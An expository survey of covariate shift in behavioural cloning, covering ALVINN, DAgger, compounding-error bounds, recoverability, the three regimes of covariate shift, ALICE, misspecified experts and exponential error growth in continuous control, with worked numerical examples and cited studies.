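# Covariate shift in behavioural cloning and whether self-generated training data can reduce it

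## Behavioural cloning and the states a policy is trained on

Behavioural cloning (BC) trains a machine to carry out a task by copying recorded examples. It belongs to imitation learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from demonstrations instead of from a reward. Engineers have used it for self-driving cars, robot arms and video games. It is appealing because it turns a problem about acting over time into ordinary supervised learning, where a program fits a function to pairs of inputs and correct outputs. This simplification also causes its best-known weakness. Once the trained system acts for itself, its actions determine which inputs come next, and those inputs may differ greatly from the recorded ones.

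Suppose a car must stay in its lane. Its *state* at any moment consists of its distance from the lane centre, its heading, its speed and the bend ahead. (A real system usually receives a camera image, which shows only part of this.) Its *action* is a steering angle. A *policy*, written π, is a rule that maps states to actions, nowadays usually a neural network. When the policy steers the car, the resulting sequence of states and actions is a *rollout*, and the number of decisions in it is the *horizon*, T. At ten steering decisions a second, a minute of driving has a horizon of 600. The *expert* supplies the demonstrations. Here the expert is a human driver, but it can also be a scripted controller or an already trained policy, as Santana (2025) notes in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*.

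### The same loss, averaged over different states

Training needs a loss, ℓ(s, π), which measures how far the policy's action in state s departs from the expert's. For steering, the squared difference between the two angles is a common choice. BC looks for the policy with the smallest average loss over the states that the expert visits:

BC objective: minimise 𝔼[ℓ(s, π)], with s drawn from d_E

Here 𝔼 means "the average of", and d_E is the expert's state distribution, or how often each state occurs while the expert drives. Nobody knows d_E exactly, so the program averages over the recorded state-action pairs.

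On the road, a different average matters:

Loss in use: 𝔼[ℓ(s, π)], with s drawn from d_π

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) compare the two objectives in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. They define d_π as the average, over all T steps, of the state distribution at each step when π has chosen every earlier action. The policy appears twice in the objective that uses d_π, so adjusting the policy changes both the actions it chooses and the states in which it has to choose them. When the dynamics are unknown, the only way to learn about d_π is to run the policy and record the states it visits.

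An example with invented numbers shows how much a policy's average error can depend on which states it is measured over. Suppose a human driver spends 99% of the time near the lane centre and 1% well off it. The cloned policy steers wrongly in 1% of the central states, where it had many training examples, and in 40% of the off-centre states, where it had few. Its average error over the human driver's states is 0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.40, or about 1.4%. If the policy itself drives and spends 30% of its time off centre, its average error is 0.70 × 0.01 + 0.30 × 0.40, or 12.7%. The error rate is about nine times higher because the policy visits off-centre states more often, while its behaviour in each state is unchanged.

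This gap between d_E and d_π is the *covariate shift* of behavioural cloning. A covariate is an input variable, and here only the distribution of inputs has shifted. The correct steering angle for a car one metre right of centre is the same during training and in use, but how often the car is in that position differs. If the car moved to a country that drives on the left, the correct action for a given view of the road would change, which would be a different problem with other remedies.

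In most machine learning, covariate shift has an outside cause, such as a new camera or a change of season, but in BC the policy itself causes much of it. Santana's list of causes for the first errors includes a network too small to reproduce the expert's behaviour, too few demonstrations and noisy sensors. Each error moves the car slightly, and the policy makes its next decision from the new position. In the worst case, the total cost grows with the square of the horizon, as the next section derives. A policy that copied the expert perfectly would produce the expert's state distribution and so would cause no shift.

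Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, describe an especially tight feedback loop in a car that learns when to brake and whose input includes its own previous action. In the recordings, a driver who was braking a moment ago is nearly always still braking, so the previous action predicts the current one very well. When the policy is driving, one mistaken touch of the brake becomes part of the next input, the policy brakes again, and the car stays stuck. Earlier work by de Haan and colleagues attributed such failures to causal confusion, in which the policy mistakes a symptom of the driver's decision for its cause. Spencer and colleagues argue that when the learner observes everything that bears on the expert's choice, the failure is instead covariate shift made worse by feedback, because enough data covering all the states would fix it. They accept that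 if some relevant variables are hidden, a policy could fail however much data it had.

### Why held-out demonstrations do not reveal the gap

The standard check in supervised learning is to hold out some recordings and measure the loss on them after training. This validation loss can show that a network has merely memorised its examples. But the held-out recordings also come from the expert, so the validation loss estimates the average loss over d_E, and a larger validation set only makes that estimate more precise. This kind of test is *open loop*, meaning that the policy outputs an action in each recorded state, but the next state comes from the recording regardless of that action. In a *closed-loop* test, the policy's action helps to produce the next state.

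Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) provide the clearest evidence that the choice of states matters, in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*. They trained 45 models in the driving simulator CARLA and compared each model's steering error on recorded driving with the share of trips it completed in an unfamiliar town. Among the half of the models with lower error, the correlation had a magnitude of only 0.39 when the validation images came from a forward-facing camera on the expert's path. Disturbing the expert's steering during the validation drives raised it to 0.54, and adding two side cameras, turned 30 degrees left and right, raised it to 0.77. The error measure stayed the same, but the validation data now included the kind of views recorded from a car that is off course. Two of the models had similar prediction error, yet one completed most of its trips and the other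 crashed on every trip.

Covariate shift is not the only cause of these weak correlations. In *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025) tested longer and more complicated CARLA routes, found an even weaker correlation than earlier studies had, and named two further causes. Recorded driving is almost entirely uneventful, so an average over it hides what happens in emergencies. Distance from the human's action is also a crude measure of safety, because a deviation to one side may lead into an empty lane while an equal deviation to the other causes a collision.

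Open-loop tests can predict closed-loop performance better if they use a better measure. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published results for driving systems on both kinds of benchmark. Distance from the human's path showed no significant relation to the closed-loop driving score (a rank correlation of −0.36 across seven systems). An open-loop score that checks each planned path for collisions, leaving the drivable area and progress ranked eight systems in nearly the same order as the closed-loop test, with a correlation of 0.90. Eight systems are few, and the rankings did not match exactly. For example, a very cautious planner came third in the open-loop ranking but fifth in the closed-loop one, where driving too slowly loses points. Open-loop testing can therefore be informative, but plain imitation error, which BC minimises,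 is a poor guide to closed-loop performance.

Error on held-out demonstrations can completely miss a policy's failure on a physical robot. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (Cowling, 2026) reports 930 trials in which a cheap robot arm had to pick up a ball and drop it in a basket. Of the model types compared, the one with the lowest held-out error succeeded in 3 of 110 trials, and in 96% of its trials the arm never left its rest pose. No held-out demonstration can contain that failure, because the demonstrator always moved eventually. Each recording did begin with a short idle stretch, and a policy that never moves scores perfectly on those frames. They are a small part of d_E but nearly all of d_π. When Cowling cut the idle stretch from the training data, success in matched models rose from 2 of 40 trials to 34 of 70, but the validation figures did not reflect the improvement.

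Some of this was ordinary covariate shift with an external cause. The room was dimmer than during recording, and in brighter light the same models started in 16 of 50 trials instead of 2. The validation error was still useful. For another of the models, it predicted success well among the trials in which the arm started, and Cowling recommends using it to decide when to stop training and to spot broken runs. Using it to decide when to stop can be risky in other settings. In *Sequence of Expert* (2025), a driving planner imitated best in open loop after 24 passes through its data, but after 18 passes it drove best in simulated traffic that reacted to it.

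### ALVINN

The problem has been known since the earliest work on behavioural cloning. In the late 1980s, Dean Pomerleau at Carnegie Mellon University built ALVINN, a small neural network that steered a converted Chevrolet van from camera images. The first version was trained on 1,200 computer-generated road scenes, which showed the road from many positions. In the paper *ALVINN*, Pomerleau warned that a network trained on real driving would need examples of returning to the road centre after a mistake, as well as examples of accurate driving. Human drivers rarely provide examples of such recoveries.

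Pomerleau used software to generate the missing states. As he describes in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1991), the software shifted each camera image sideways, seven times to the left and seven to the right in steps of 25 centimetres, to produce 14 further images of the road as it would look from a van that had strayed. The driver's steering direction was wrong for these views, so the software corrected it as well. *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* gives the rule for choosing the new direction, which had to bring the displaced van to the point the driver had been heading for, a fixed distance ahead. The network trained on a store of 200 scenes, and 15 new ones replaced 15 old ones in each cycle. After about five minutes of training on a person's driving, it could steer the van at up to 20 miles per hour.

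The trick worked for road following because the camera's position above the ground was known, so both the image and the label could be computed from geometry, and because an engineer could list the few ways of going wrong. Few tasks are this simple. For a robot hand holding a cup, or a car in dense traffic, it is hard to guess which mistakes a policy will make and even harder to draw the resulting scene. The alternative is to let the policy act and record the states it reaches.

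### Three choices behind "self-generated data"

Training data from the learner's own rollouts have many names, and "self-generated" covers methods with little in common. Three separate choices define such a method.

In plain BC, the expert determines the training states by driving. In ALVINN, the engineer determined them by setting the size of the shifts. With self-generated data, the learner determines them, so the training set includes the learner's actual mistakes.

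A rollout shows where the car went and how the policy steered, but not how the policy should have steered. Methods differ mainly in where they get the labels for correct steering.

A program may store the states from every rollout, only from rollouts that ended well, or only from the most recent rollouts. This choice already mattered in ALVINN, which stored 200 scenes. On a long straight road, near-identical scenes would have replaced the scenes of bends, so Pomerleau had to devise replacement rules to prevent it.

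The table lists the main combinations for a car that has drifted to the right under its own steering. In every row, the states come from the learner's own driving.

| Source of the label | Label for the drifted car | What is typically kept |
|---|---|---|
| The expert | The angle the human driver would choose from there | Everything, as in DAgger, the method of Ross and colleagues |
| A stronger model | The angle a more capable or better-informed model would choose | Everything, or the labels that pass a check |
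| The learner's own actions | The angle the learner did choose | Only rollouts that succeeded or scored well |
| Recorded demonstrations | An angle that leads back towards a recorded path | States close enough to a recording for the correction to make sense |

The rows differ in how much new information they add. An expert's label can correct the drift directly but takes the expert's time. Using the learner's own action as a label adds no information by itself, because the policy already takes that action, so any improvement has to come from choosing which rollouts to keep. Recorded demonstrations lie in between. They require no more of the expert's time, but someone must work out what they imply for states that no demonstrator visited. In a related approach, Spencer and colleagues use a simulator and stored demonstrations to adjust the training loss for the shift without querying the expert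 again.

Whichever combination an engineer chooses, the retrained policy should have a lower loss on the states it now reaches itself, and it should do the task better. Measuring this loss requires fresh rollouts, because retraining changes d_π and the stored states came from earlier policies. It also requires trustworthy reference actions, because any policy has zero loss against its own actions. Task performance has to be checked as well, because a policy can have a low loss without doing the task. For example, a robot arm that never leaves its rest pose makes no errors if the recorded instruction there is to hold still.

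## How small errors add up over a long task

Held-out demonstrations measure a policy's error on the expert's states, but not how much that error will reduce performance over a whole task. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved an upper limit on this loss that grows with the square of the number of steps in the task. Researchers have argued ever since about when behavioural cloning does that badly.

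### The quadratic bound

Take the simplest loss, which is 1 when the policy's action differs from the expert's and 0 when they agree. Its average over the expert's states is the one-step error, ε. With ε = 0.001, the policy would choose differently from the expert in one of every thousand states that the expert visits. Let each step of the task cost between 0 and 1, and let J(π) stand for the expected total cost when policy π acts for all T steps. Then

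J(π) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

The proof is short if the expert always takes the same action in the same state, and Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, sketch it in roughly the following way. Write ε₁ for the probability that the policy disagrees with the expert at step 1, ε₂ for step 2 and so on, all while the expert is driving. Their average is ε. Now let the policy drive. Until its first mistake it has done exactly what the expert would have done, so it meets the expert's states, and the chance that its first mistake comes at step t is at most ε_t. After that mistake a low error on the expert's states guarantees nothing. In the worst case every remaining step costs 1, which adds at most T − t + 1 to the total. Summing over every step at which the first mistake could come gives

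extra cost ≤ Tε₁ + (T − 1)ε₂ + … + ε_T ≤ T(ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_T) = T²ε

One factor of T comes from the number of chances to make a mistake, and the other from the number of steps a single mistake can spoil.

Suppose a policy has a 0.001 chance of making a mistake at each step of a 100-step task and never recovers from its first mistake, so every step from then on is bad. The probability that step t is bad is 1 − 0.999^t, the chance of at least one mistake so far. Adding these probabilities over the 100 steps gives an average of about 4.9 bad steps per run, compared with the upper bound of 10. If someone corrected each mistake immediately, the average would be 0.1. About 90% of runs contain no mistakes, and the rest average about 51 bad steps.

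The table repeats the calculation for longer tasks, again with ε = 0.001. The 600-step row corresponds to the one-minute drive in the previous section.

| Horizon T | Bad steps if someone repairs each mistake at once | Bad steps if the policy never recovers | Bound, T²ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 18.8 | 40 |
| 600 | 0.6 | 149 | 360 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 | 1,000 |

Going from 100 to 200 steps nearly quadruples the number of bad steps. The growth slows later because a run of T steps cannot contain more than T bad ones, so T is the useful limit for very long tasks.

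The policy in the worked case reaches only about half of the bound, because many of its mistakes come late and affect few later steps. The bound is exact if all the error falls at the start. For example, suppose a route begins at a fork, with no way back from the wrong branch, and a policy takes that branch in 10% of runs but otherwise drives perfectly. Then ε₁ = 0.1 and every other ε_t is zero, so the average over 100 steps is ε = 0.001. All 100 steps are bad in a tenth of the runs, so the expected cost is 10, which equals T²ε. The same arithmetic applies to Ross and Bagnell's example, in which the cloned policy costs (1 − εT)J(expert) + T²ε, as Ross and colleagues report it.

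They also cite an older example by Kääriäinen, in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. The formula fits a process in which a mistake makes all later outputs wrong until another mistake cancels it. Even with these cancellations, an error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps leads to about 4.7 wrong outputs.

The bound is tight in the sense that no smaller bound holds for *every* policy with one-step error ε, but BC need not produce the worst of those policies. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that in Ross and Bagnell's example, BC copies the expert perfectly after a single demonstration. BC likewise needs only one recorded drive to learn which branch to take at the fork.

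A fairer test of BC is how many demonstrations it needs. Rajaraman and colleagues analysed this for tasks with a finite number of states, |S|, where the right action may differ at every state and time step. With a deterministic expert and N demonstrations, BC falls short of the expert by at most order |S|T²/N, where T is the horizon. In the worst case no other method does better, even one that can query the expert while it acts. The quadratic dependence on the horizon in this setting therefore comes from the problem rather than from BC.

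### Recoverability

After a wrong turn at the fork, even the expert could not save the run. On an ordinary road, a human who took over after one bad steering angle would be back in the lane within seconds. *Recoverability* measures this difference. Let Q_t(s, a) be the expected cost of the rest of the task if the car takes action a in state s at step t and the expert makes every later decision. The recoverability constant, u, is the largest value of

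Q_t(s, a) − Q_t(s, the expert's action)

over all steps, all actions and all states that the policy can reach. A small u means that one wrong action costs little once the expert is back in control.

Ross and colleagues use u to prove a second bound:

J(π) ≤ J(expert) + uTε_π

Here ε_π is the one-step error on the policy's own states, d_π. The proof starts with the expert acting at all T steps, then has the policy act at the first step, then the first two, and so on until it acts at all of them. Each change replaces one expert decision with a policy decision, and the expert still acts at every later step. The change therefore adds at most u, and only if the two decisions differ.

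At the fork, u is as large as T, so the bound is quadratic again. If the expert can return within a few steps to the states it would otherwise have been in, u is a small constant however long the task is. When the cost is the number of disagreements with the expert, u is at most 1, because no disagreement can occur after the expert takes over.

A small u is not enough for BC to perform well, however. u depends on the task and the expert, but the bound is small only if ε_π is also small, and BC only reduces the error on d_E. A cloned driver may be unable to steer back to the lane centre on a road where any human could. DAgger collects expert labels for the states that the learner reaches, which reduces ε_π directly, so its cost is linear in T when u is constant.

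### How many demonstrations BC needs

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that, for the kind of policy most engineers train, the number of demonstrations BC needs does not have to grow with T², even without querying the expert during the learner's rollouts. For more than a decade, people had usually taken the earlier results to mean that avoiding this growth required such queries.

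They measure performance in reward instead of cost, and they assume that the total reward of a run lies between 0 and some number R. Training uses the *logarithmic loss*, log(1/p), where p is the probability that the policy gives to the expert's recorded action. The loss is zero when p = 1 and grows without limit as p approaches zero. It is the usual loss for language models, among many other networks. The *policy class*, Π, is the set of all policies that the chosen network can represent. Suppose that Π is finite and contains the expert, and that the expert is deterministic. Then after training on n demonstrations, with probability at least 1 − δ,

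J(expert) − J(π) ≤ 8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

The term log|Π| grows with the number of candidate policies the demonstrations have to rule out. The horizon T affects the bound only through R. If every step can earn up to 1, then R = T and the shortfall grows linearly with the horizon. If a run earns only a single point for success, then R = 1 and the length of the run makes no difference. The older analysis had RT in place of R, which gives T² when every step can earn a reward.

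The result depends on log|Π| staying constant as T grows. This is possible when the same network acts at every step (*parameter sharing*), as in almost all practical imitation learning. If each step has a separate policy, log|Π| grows in proportion to T and the quadratic growth returns. The new result therefore does not contradict that of Rajaraman and colleagues, who let the right action change from step to step.

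The older argument gives a bound that is too large by a factor of T because it combines two inequalities that are never exact in the same problem. The first bounds the one-step error after n demonstrations at about log|Π|/n. The second multiplies this error by RT, because a policy with one-step error ε may go wrong in a fraction Tε of its runs and lose up to R in each.

Multiplying the one-step error ε by the number of steps T can overstate how often a trained policy fails. Suppose two policies both have ε = 0.001 over 100 steps. A "scattered" policy makes a single mistake in 10% of runs and none in the rest. A "concentrated" policy is wrong at every step in 0.1% of runs and perfect in the rest. Fifty demonstrations will almost certainly include one that contradicts the scattered policy, so BC will reject it, but rejecting the concentrated policy may take thousands. The policies that survive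 training with a relatively high one-step error are therefore concentrated ones, which fail in 0.1% of runs rather than the 10% that multiplying by T would allow.

Foster and colleagues avoid the loss by counting runs instead of steps. They measure the distance between two policies by the probability that the policies disagree at least once in a run. If the expert is deterministic, this probability is the same whether the states come from the expert's run or the learner's, because both runs are identical up to the first disagreement. The T²ε bound remains correct because it covers the worst policy with a given one-step error, while the new bound covers only policies that BC would select from n complete demonstrations.

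Foster and colleagues also prove that expert queries cannot improve on this linear growth without further assumptions. They construct a task with two states, two actions and two candidate policies, in which one wrong action lowers the total reward by at most 1. Even with queries, any learner falls short of the expert by at least a constant times T/n.

Queries do help under further assumptions. With separate policies for each time step, a version of DAgger replaces R in the bound with the recoverability constant, which may be far smaller. Queries can also help when part of the expert's behaviour is needlessly hard to copy. In one two-step task, the expert's opening action follows a complicated random pattern that an offline learner needs very many demonstrations to reproduce. A learner that can query the expert doesn't have to copy the opening action and can instead learn the simple correction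 that follows it. Foster and colleagues call this example somewhat contrived, but they expect queries to be useful in practice for similar reasons.

### The experiments, and the assumptions behind them

To test the theory, Foster and colleagues trained policies for tasks of 50 to 500 steps. In Walker2d, the policy controls the joints of a simulated two-legged figure that has to walk to the right. In BeamRider, an Atari game, the policy sees the screen and has to destroy enemies. The experts were neural networks trained by reinforcement learning that always took their most probable action. The researchers scaled rewards so that the expert averaged 1 at every task length and longer tasks did not count for more.

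In Walker2d the imitator's shortfall was about the same at all horizons. In BeamRider it was slightly smaller at longer horizons, possibly because a longer recording contains more examples. In one Walker2d training run with the logarithmic loss, validation loss tracked reward closely, unlike in the driving studies of the previous section. With squared error it tracked reward less closely, and some policies with about the same validation loss earned different rewards.

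The imitators had the same network architecture as the experts, so the policy class was certain to contain the expert. The experiments therefore confirm the theory in a setting where its main assumption holds by design. In two other tasks the shortfall did grow with the horizon, clearly when a small language model had to close brackets in the right order and slightly in a simple driving game. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the experts having to be more complex for longer tasks. The size of the expert networks' weights fits that explanation, although it is only an indirect measure of complexity.

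Outside such experiments, several assumptions can fail:

- The policy class may not contain the expert, for example because a robot lacks a sense that its human demonstrator uses.
- Training may stop short of the best policy. With the logarithmic loss, the leftover training error adds a term that does not grow with the horizon. With the 0–1 loss it can grow with the horizon again.
- A longer task may need a more complex policy, or separate policies for different stages.
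- The expert may act partly at random. The shortfall then shrinks with √n instead of n, and in the worst case the number of demonstrations needed grows with T² even if the learner may query the expert.
- The recordings may contain slips that nobody wants the policy to copy.
- In continuous control, where a copied action is almost never exactly right, errors can grow exponentially with the horizon, as the next section explains.

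### Three regimes of covariate shift

Three years before this result, Spencer and colleagues had already sorted imitation problems by whether the policy class contains the expert. Their second criterion was how much more often the learner reaches a state than the expert does. They measured this with C, the largest ratio, across all states, of a state's frequency under d_π to its frequency under d_E. In the lane-keeping example of the previous section, the human was off centre 1% of the time and the cloned policy 30%, so C is 30. If the learner reaches a state that the expert never visits, C is infinite.

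| Regime | Policy class contains the expert? | Ratio C | Extra cost of BC with unlimited demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Yes | Any | None |
| "Goldilocks" | No | Finite | At most TCuε or T²ε, whichever is smaller |
| Hard | No | Infinite | Up to T²ε |

In the easy regime, a large enough network and plenty of data solve the problem, because BC can drive ε to zero. Spencer and colleagues found that popular test tasks fall in this regime. With 25 demonstrations, plain BC scored 5,349 in Walker2d against the expert's 5,496, and 4,605 in HalfCheetah, another simulated runner, against 4,487. The widest gap was in the four-legged Ant task, with 3,353 against 4,186, and scores there varied greatly from run to run. Spencer and colleagues traced some earlier reports of poor BC performance to weak training or unsuitable networks. Foster and colleagues later also used Walker2d, so their success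 with it is weak evidence about the harder regimes.

In the hard regime, a drone might learn to fly through a forest from a pilot who always keeps well clear of the trees, so no recording shows what to do when a trunk is a few centimetres away. If the drone's network cannot reproduce the pilot's flying exactly, the drone will sometimes get that close, and someone has to label the correct action. Spencer and colleagues conclude that such cases require repeated access to the expert.

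In the Goldilocks regime, between the easy and hard ones, the policy cannot copy the expert perfectly, but the demonstrations contain some examples of every state it will reach. "Feedback in Imitation Learning: The Three Regimes of Covariate Shift" suggests that many real problems may belong to this regime. Plain BC still does poorly here when C is large. For a 600-step drive with C = 30 and u = 1, its error bound is one-twentieth of T²ε but thirty times Tε.

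### Latching, and a remedy without new labels

The braking car of the previous section shows how a policy can have a small ε and still fail for a long time. Suppose a recording of 1,000 steps contains two long stretches of braking. A policy that always repeats the previous action disagrees with the driver at only four steps, when the braking starts or stops, so its one-step error is 0.4%. A real network that relies almost entirely on the previous action will have a similar error. Yet a single mistaken touch of the brake can leave the car stuck, a failure that Spencer and colleagues call *latching*.

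A human could end the episode at once by releasing the pedal, so one wrong action is easy to recover from. The cloned policy nevertheless behaves like the policy in the worked case that never recovers. Leaving the previous action out of the input does not always solve this. Spencer and colleagues note that policies often need it to act smoothly, and other inputs, such as the car's speed, can carry much of the same information.

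The driver's recordings include moments when the brake was on and the right action was to release it, but these are so rare that a policy can get them wrong and still have a low average error. More expert labels are unnecessary here because the recordings already contain the correct action. They don't show how often the policy will reach such states, but an engineer can find out by running it in a simulator.

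Spencer and colleagues call their method ALICE, for Aggregate Losses to Imitate Cached Experts. It runs the current policy in the simulator, compares the states it reaches with those in the demonstrations, and estimates the ratio d_π/d_E for each recorded state, which becomes that state's weight in the training loss. In the lane-keeping example, off-centre recordings receive a weight of 0.30/0.01, or 30, and central ones a weight of 0.70/0.99, or about 0.7. The weighted error on the human's recordings is then 12.7%, the same as the policy's error on its own states. If the network cannot be accurate everywhere, training with these weights favours accuracy off centre. Retraining changes which states the policy visits, so ALICE repeats the cycle and trains each new policy on the losses from all rounds so far.

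If the estimated ratios are off by γ on average, the extra cost is at most Tu(ε + γ), where ε is now the weighted error. This bound grows linearly with T if u is constant. Spencer and colleagues also describe a version that compares the states that the learner's and the expert's actions lead to, and another that combines this comparison with the weights.

The guarantee depends on strong assumptions, including unlimited demonstrations. A real data set may contain only a few off-centre examples, and a weight of 30 makes the policy depend heavily on them. The ratios are also hard to estimate, and Spencer and colleagues recommend damping extreme values. Their standard benchmarks do not provide evidence that ALICE improves on BC, because BC already performed so close to the expert that there was no room for improvement.

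Independent work supports the idea that knowledge of the environment can replace expert queries. Rajaraman and colleagues showed that a learner that knows exactly how actions change the state can reduce the T² in their bound to T^(3/2), using only the original demonstrations.

### Experts that the policy cannot copy

Work from 2025 and 2026 has focused on the assumption that the policy class contains the expert. Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) give practical reasons why this assumption often fails in *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification*. At a junction, a human driver understands a hand gesture that the car's software cannot recognise. A humanoid robot has different joints from the person it copies. Even two robots of the same model differ because of wear and small manufacturing faults. More data or computing power does not remove the errors these differences cause.

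The learner's error can be large even when nothing compounds. *Inverse Q-Learning Done Right* (2025) describes a task with a single state, in which the expert prefers the lowest-numbered and highest-numbered actions to those in between. In every policy available to the learner, an action's probability either only rises or only falls as its number increases, so the learner can't copy the expert well, however much data it has.

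Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, studied how the effect of such a mismatch depends on the horizon T. (Foster and Block co-wrote both papers.) They compare each policy's distribution of complete runs with the expert's, and use the closest policy in the class as the benchmark. Ideally, the policy BC learns would be at most a constant factor further from the expert than this benchmark. With the logarithmic loss, the factor grows at least in proportion to T, even with unlimited data, and it can be infinite in extreme cases, such as when policies give zero probability to something the expert does.

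Changing the per-step loss does not solve the problem. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that every method that fits the policy step by step using such losses, including an early online method by Ross and Bagnell, has a factor that grows with T. They acknowledge as a weakness that the mismatch in their construction is exponentially small in T, so the result may not describe mismatches of a realistic size.

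They also found an offline method whose factor stays constant. It scores whole demonstrations and compares each candidate policy with its strongest alternative in the class, which is far too slow for large networks. For one simple family of models, they prove under a standard cryptographic assumption that no fast algorithm can come near a constant factor. So the demonstrations contain enough information to find a policy about as good as the best in the class, but finding it can take too much computation. This is compatible with the hard regime of Spencer and colleagues, because the best policy in the class may itself be poor. A policy that errs on 0.1% of steps can go wrong in 10% of 100-step runs.

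Espinosa-Dice and colleagues let the learner practise in the environment, as ALICE does, without querying the expert again. Their method alternates between looking for a reward function under which the expert outperforms the learner and training the learner to earn more of that reward. Practice can start from states in the demonstrations to save time. They prove that, under a stated condition, this prevents error from growing quadratically with the length of the task, even if the learner cannot copy the expert.

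However, some of those starting points are useless to a limited learner. For example, a robot may be able to finish a backflip from the halfway point but never reach it by itself. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues therefore add starting states from other sources, such as imperfect robot demonstrations. In their simulated control and walking tasks, the added states helped more when they resembled those that a good policy for that robot would visit.

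A policy can also stop before an error spreads. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) uses a set of validating policies to check the acting policy, which stops when it is too uncertain to continue. The paper extends this method to experts outside the policy class, where the guarantee weakens gradually as it becomes more likely that the best available policy will depart from the expert at any point in a run.

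The most direct reply to Foster and colleagues is *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which keeps the expert inside the policy class but allows the demonstrations to be noisy. At each step, with probability η, an action from a noise source replaces the expert's. The learner sees only the noisy actions but has to perform as well as the clean expert. Once η exceeds roughly 1/T, where T is the horizon, the number of demonstrations that BC needs grows exponentially with T. With η = 0.2 and 31 steps, for example, only about one demonstration in a thousand is free of noise. The others may leave the clean expert's path, so the data contain little information about its later stages. A learner that acts for itself can follow that path much further and query the noisy expert there as often as necessary. If it knows how the noise behaves, the number of rounds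 it needs grows only polynomially with T.

Sriraman and colleagues tested this on adding 31 numbers modulo 7 and on school mathematics problems. With a very noisy teacher, their method, which queries the teacher about the student's own attempts, clearly outperformed behavioural cloning. With a clean teacher the two were comparable, as Foster and colleagues would predict. The noise matters because the student has to do better than the teacher it observes. If the student only had to match the noisy teacher, including its mistakes, queries would bring no general advantage.

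## Faster error growth in continuous control, and remedies that need no learner rollouts

The bounds in the previous section depend on how often a policy chooses a wrong action. This measure suits a discrete choice, such as which way to turn at a fork in the road, but a steering angle is a real number. If the driver chose 5 degrees and the network outputs 4.98, the 0–1 loss counts the action as wrong. Nearly every action of such a policy is wrong by this measure, so ε is close to 1 and the T²ε bound is vacuous.

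Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove a simple version of this in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*. A learner sees n exact examples of a function on the interval from 0 to 1 whose slope never exceeds 1. It can get within about 1/n of the function, but its expected 0–1 loss is 1, however large n is. The result of Foster and colleagues has the same limitation, because it measures how often two policies disagree, however small the difference. Rounding every angle to the nearest degree would leave a finite set of actions, but the rounding error would remain, and it can grow during a run like any other error.

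In continuous control, the useful measure of an action error is therefore its size, and its effect depends largely on whether the system shrinks or amplifies it.

### Incremental stability

Imagine two copies of a system that start in slightly different states or receive slightly different actions. If the copies always come together again quickly, the system is *incrementally stable*. Formally, there are constants B ≥ 1 and ρ between 0 and 1 such that

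‖s_{t+1} − s′_{t+1}‖ ≤ Bρ^t ‖s_1 − s′_1‖ + B Σ_{j=1…t} ρ^(t−j) ‖a_j − a′_j‖

for all starting states and all sequences of actions. Here s and a are the states and actions of one copy, s′ and a′ are those of the other, and ‖·‖ is the size of a difference. The effect of every difference fades by a factor of ρ per step. With B = 1 and ρ = 0.9, a single action error of 0.01 shifts the next state by at most 0.01 and the state 20 steps later by at most 0.0012. Even if an error of that size occurs at every step, the shift never exceeds 0.01/(1 − 0.9), or 0.1, however long the run.

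A system can be stable in this sense either on its own or only when someone corrects it. A marble in a bowl is stable *without feedback* because it rolls back when pushed. Control engineers call this open-loop stability. A broom balanced upright on a hand is stable only *under the expert*, a skilled person who sees it tilt and moves the hand. This is closed-loop stability, and in this case a and a′ in the inequality stand for disturbances added to the expert's actions.

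Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, describe incremental stability as the continuous counterpart of recoverability. Stability under the expert limits the effect of small disturbances but, as with recoverability, does not protect a bad learner, because the learner's own errors may not stay small.

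### A small error multiplied at every step

A system with one line of dynamics, adapted from an example by Simchowitz and colleagues, shows how this happens:

s_{t+1} = c·s_t + a_t, where c is either +1.1 or −1.1

Let s be the distance in metres from a target. The expert knows c and chooses a = −c·s, which returns the state to the target in one step. If every demonstration starts at the target, every recording shows state 0 and action 0 for both values of c.

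Close to the target, a smooth policy that has learned to output 0 at the target behaves like a = k·s for some number k. Each step then multiplies a deviation by k + 1.1 if c is +1.1, and by k − 1.1 if c is −1.1. For the deviation to shrink in both cases, both factors would have to lie between −1 and 1, which is impossible because they are 2.2 apart. So whatever the value of k, the deviation grows by a factor of at least 1.1 per step for one of the two signs of c. At a factor of 1.1, a deviation of one millimetre becomes 12 centimetres after 50 steps and almost 14 metres after 100, even though the policy has zero error on the demonstrations.

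### The two lower bounds

Simchowitz and colleagues prove that no offline method can avoid this kind of growth in general. Their first lower bound concerns systems that are stable both without feedback and under a smooth, deterministic expert. It covers *simple* policies, whose average action depends smoothly on the current state alone. A simple policy may add random noise, provided the noise has the same distribution in every state. Let ε_n be the size of action error that a suitable method can reach on the expert's states with n demonstrations. For every method that returns simple policies, there is a system in the family on which the extra cost is at least a constant times

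1.05^T · ε_n

up to a cap that depends on how sharply the policy may react to changes in the state. The factor 1.05^T is about 130 for 100 steps and about 17,000 for 200.

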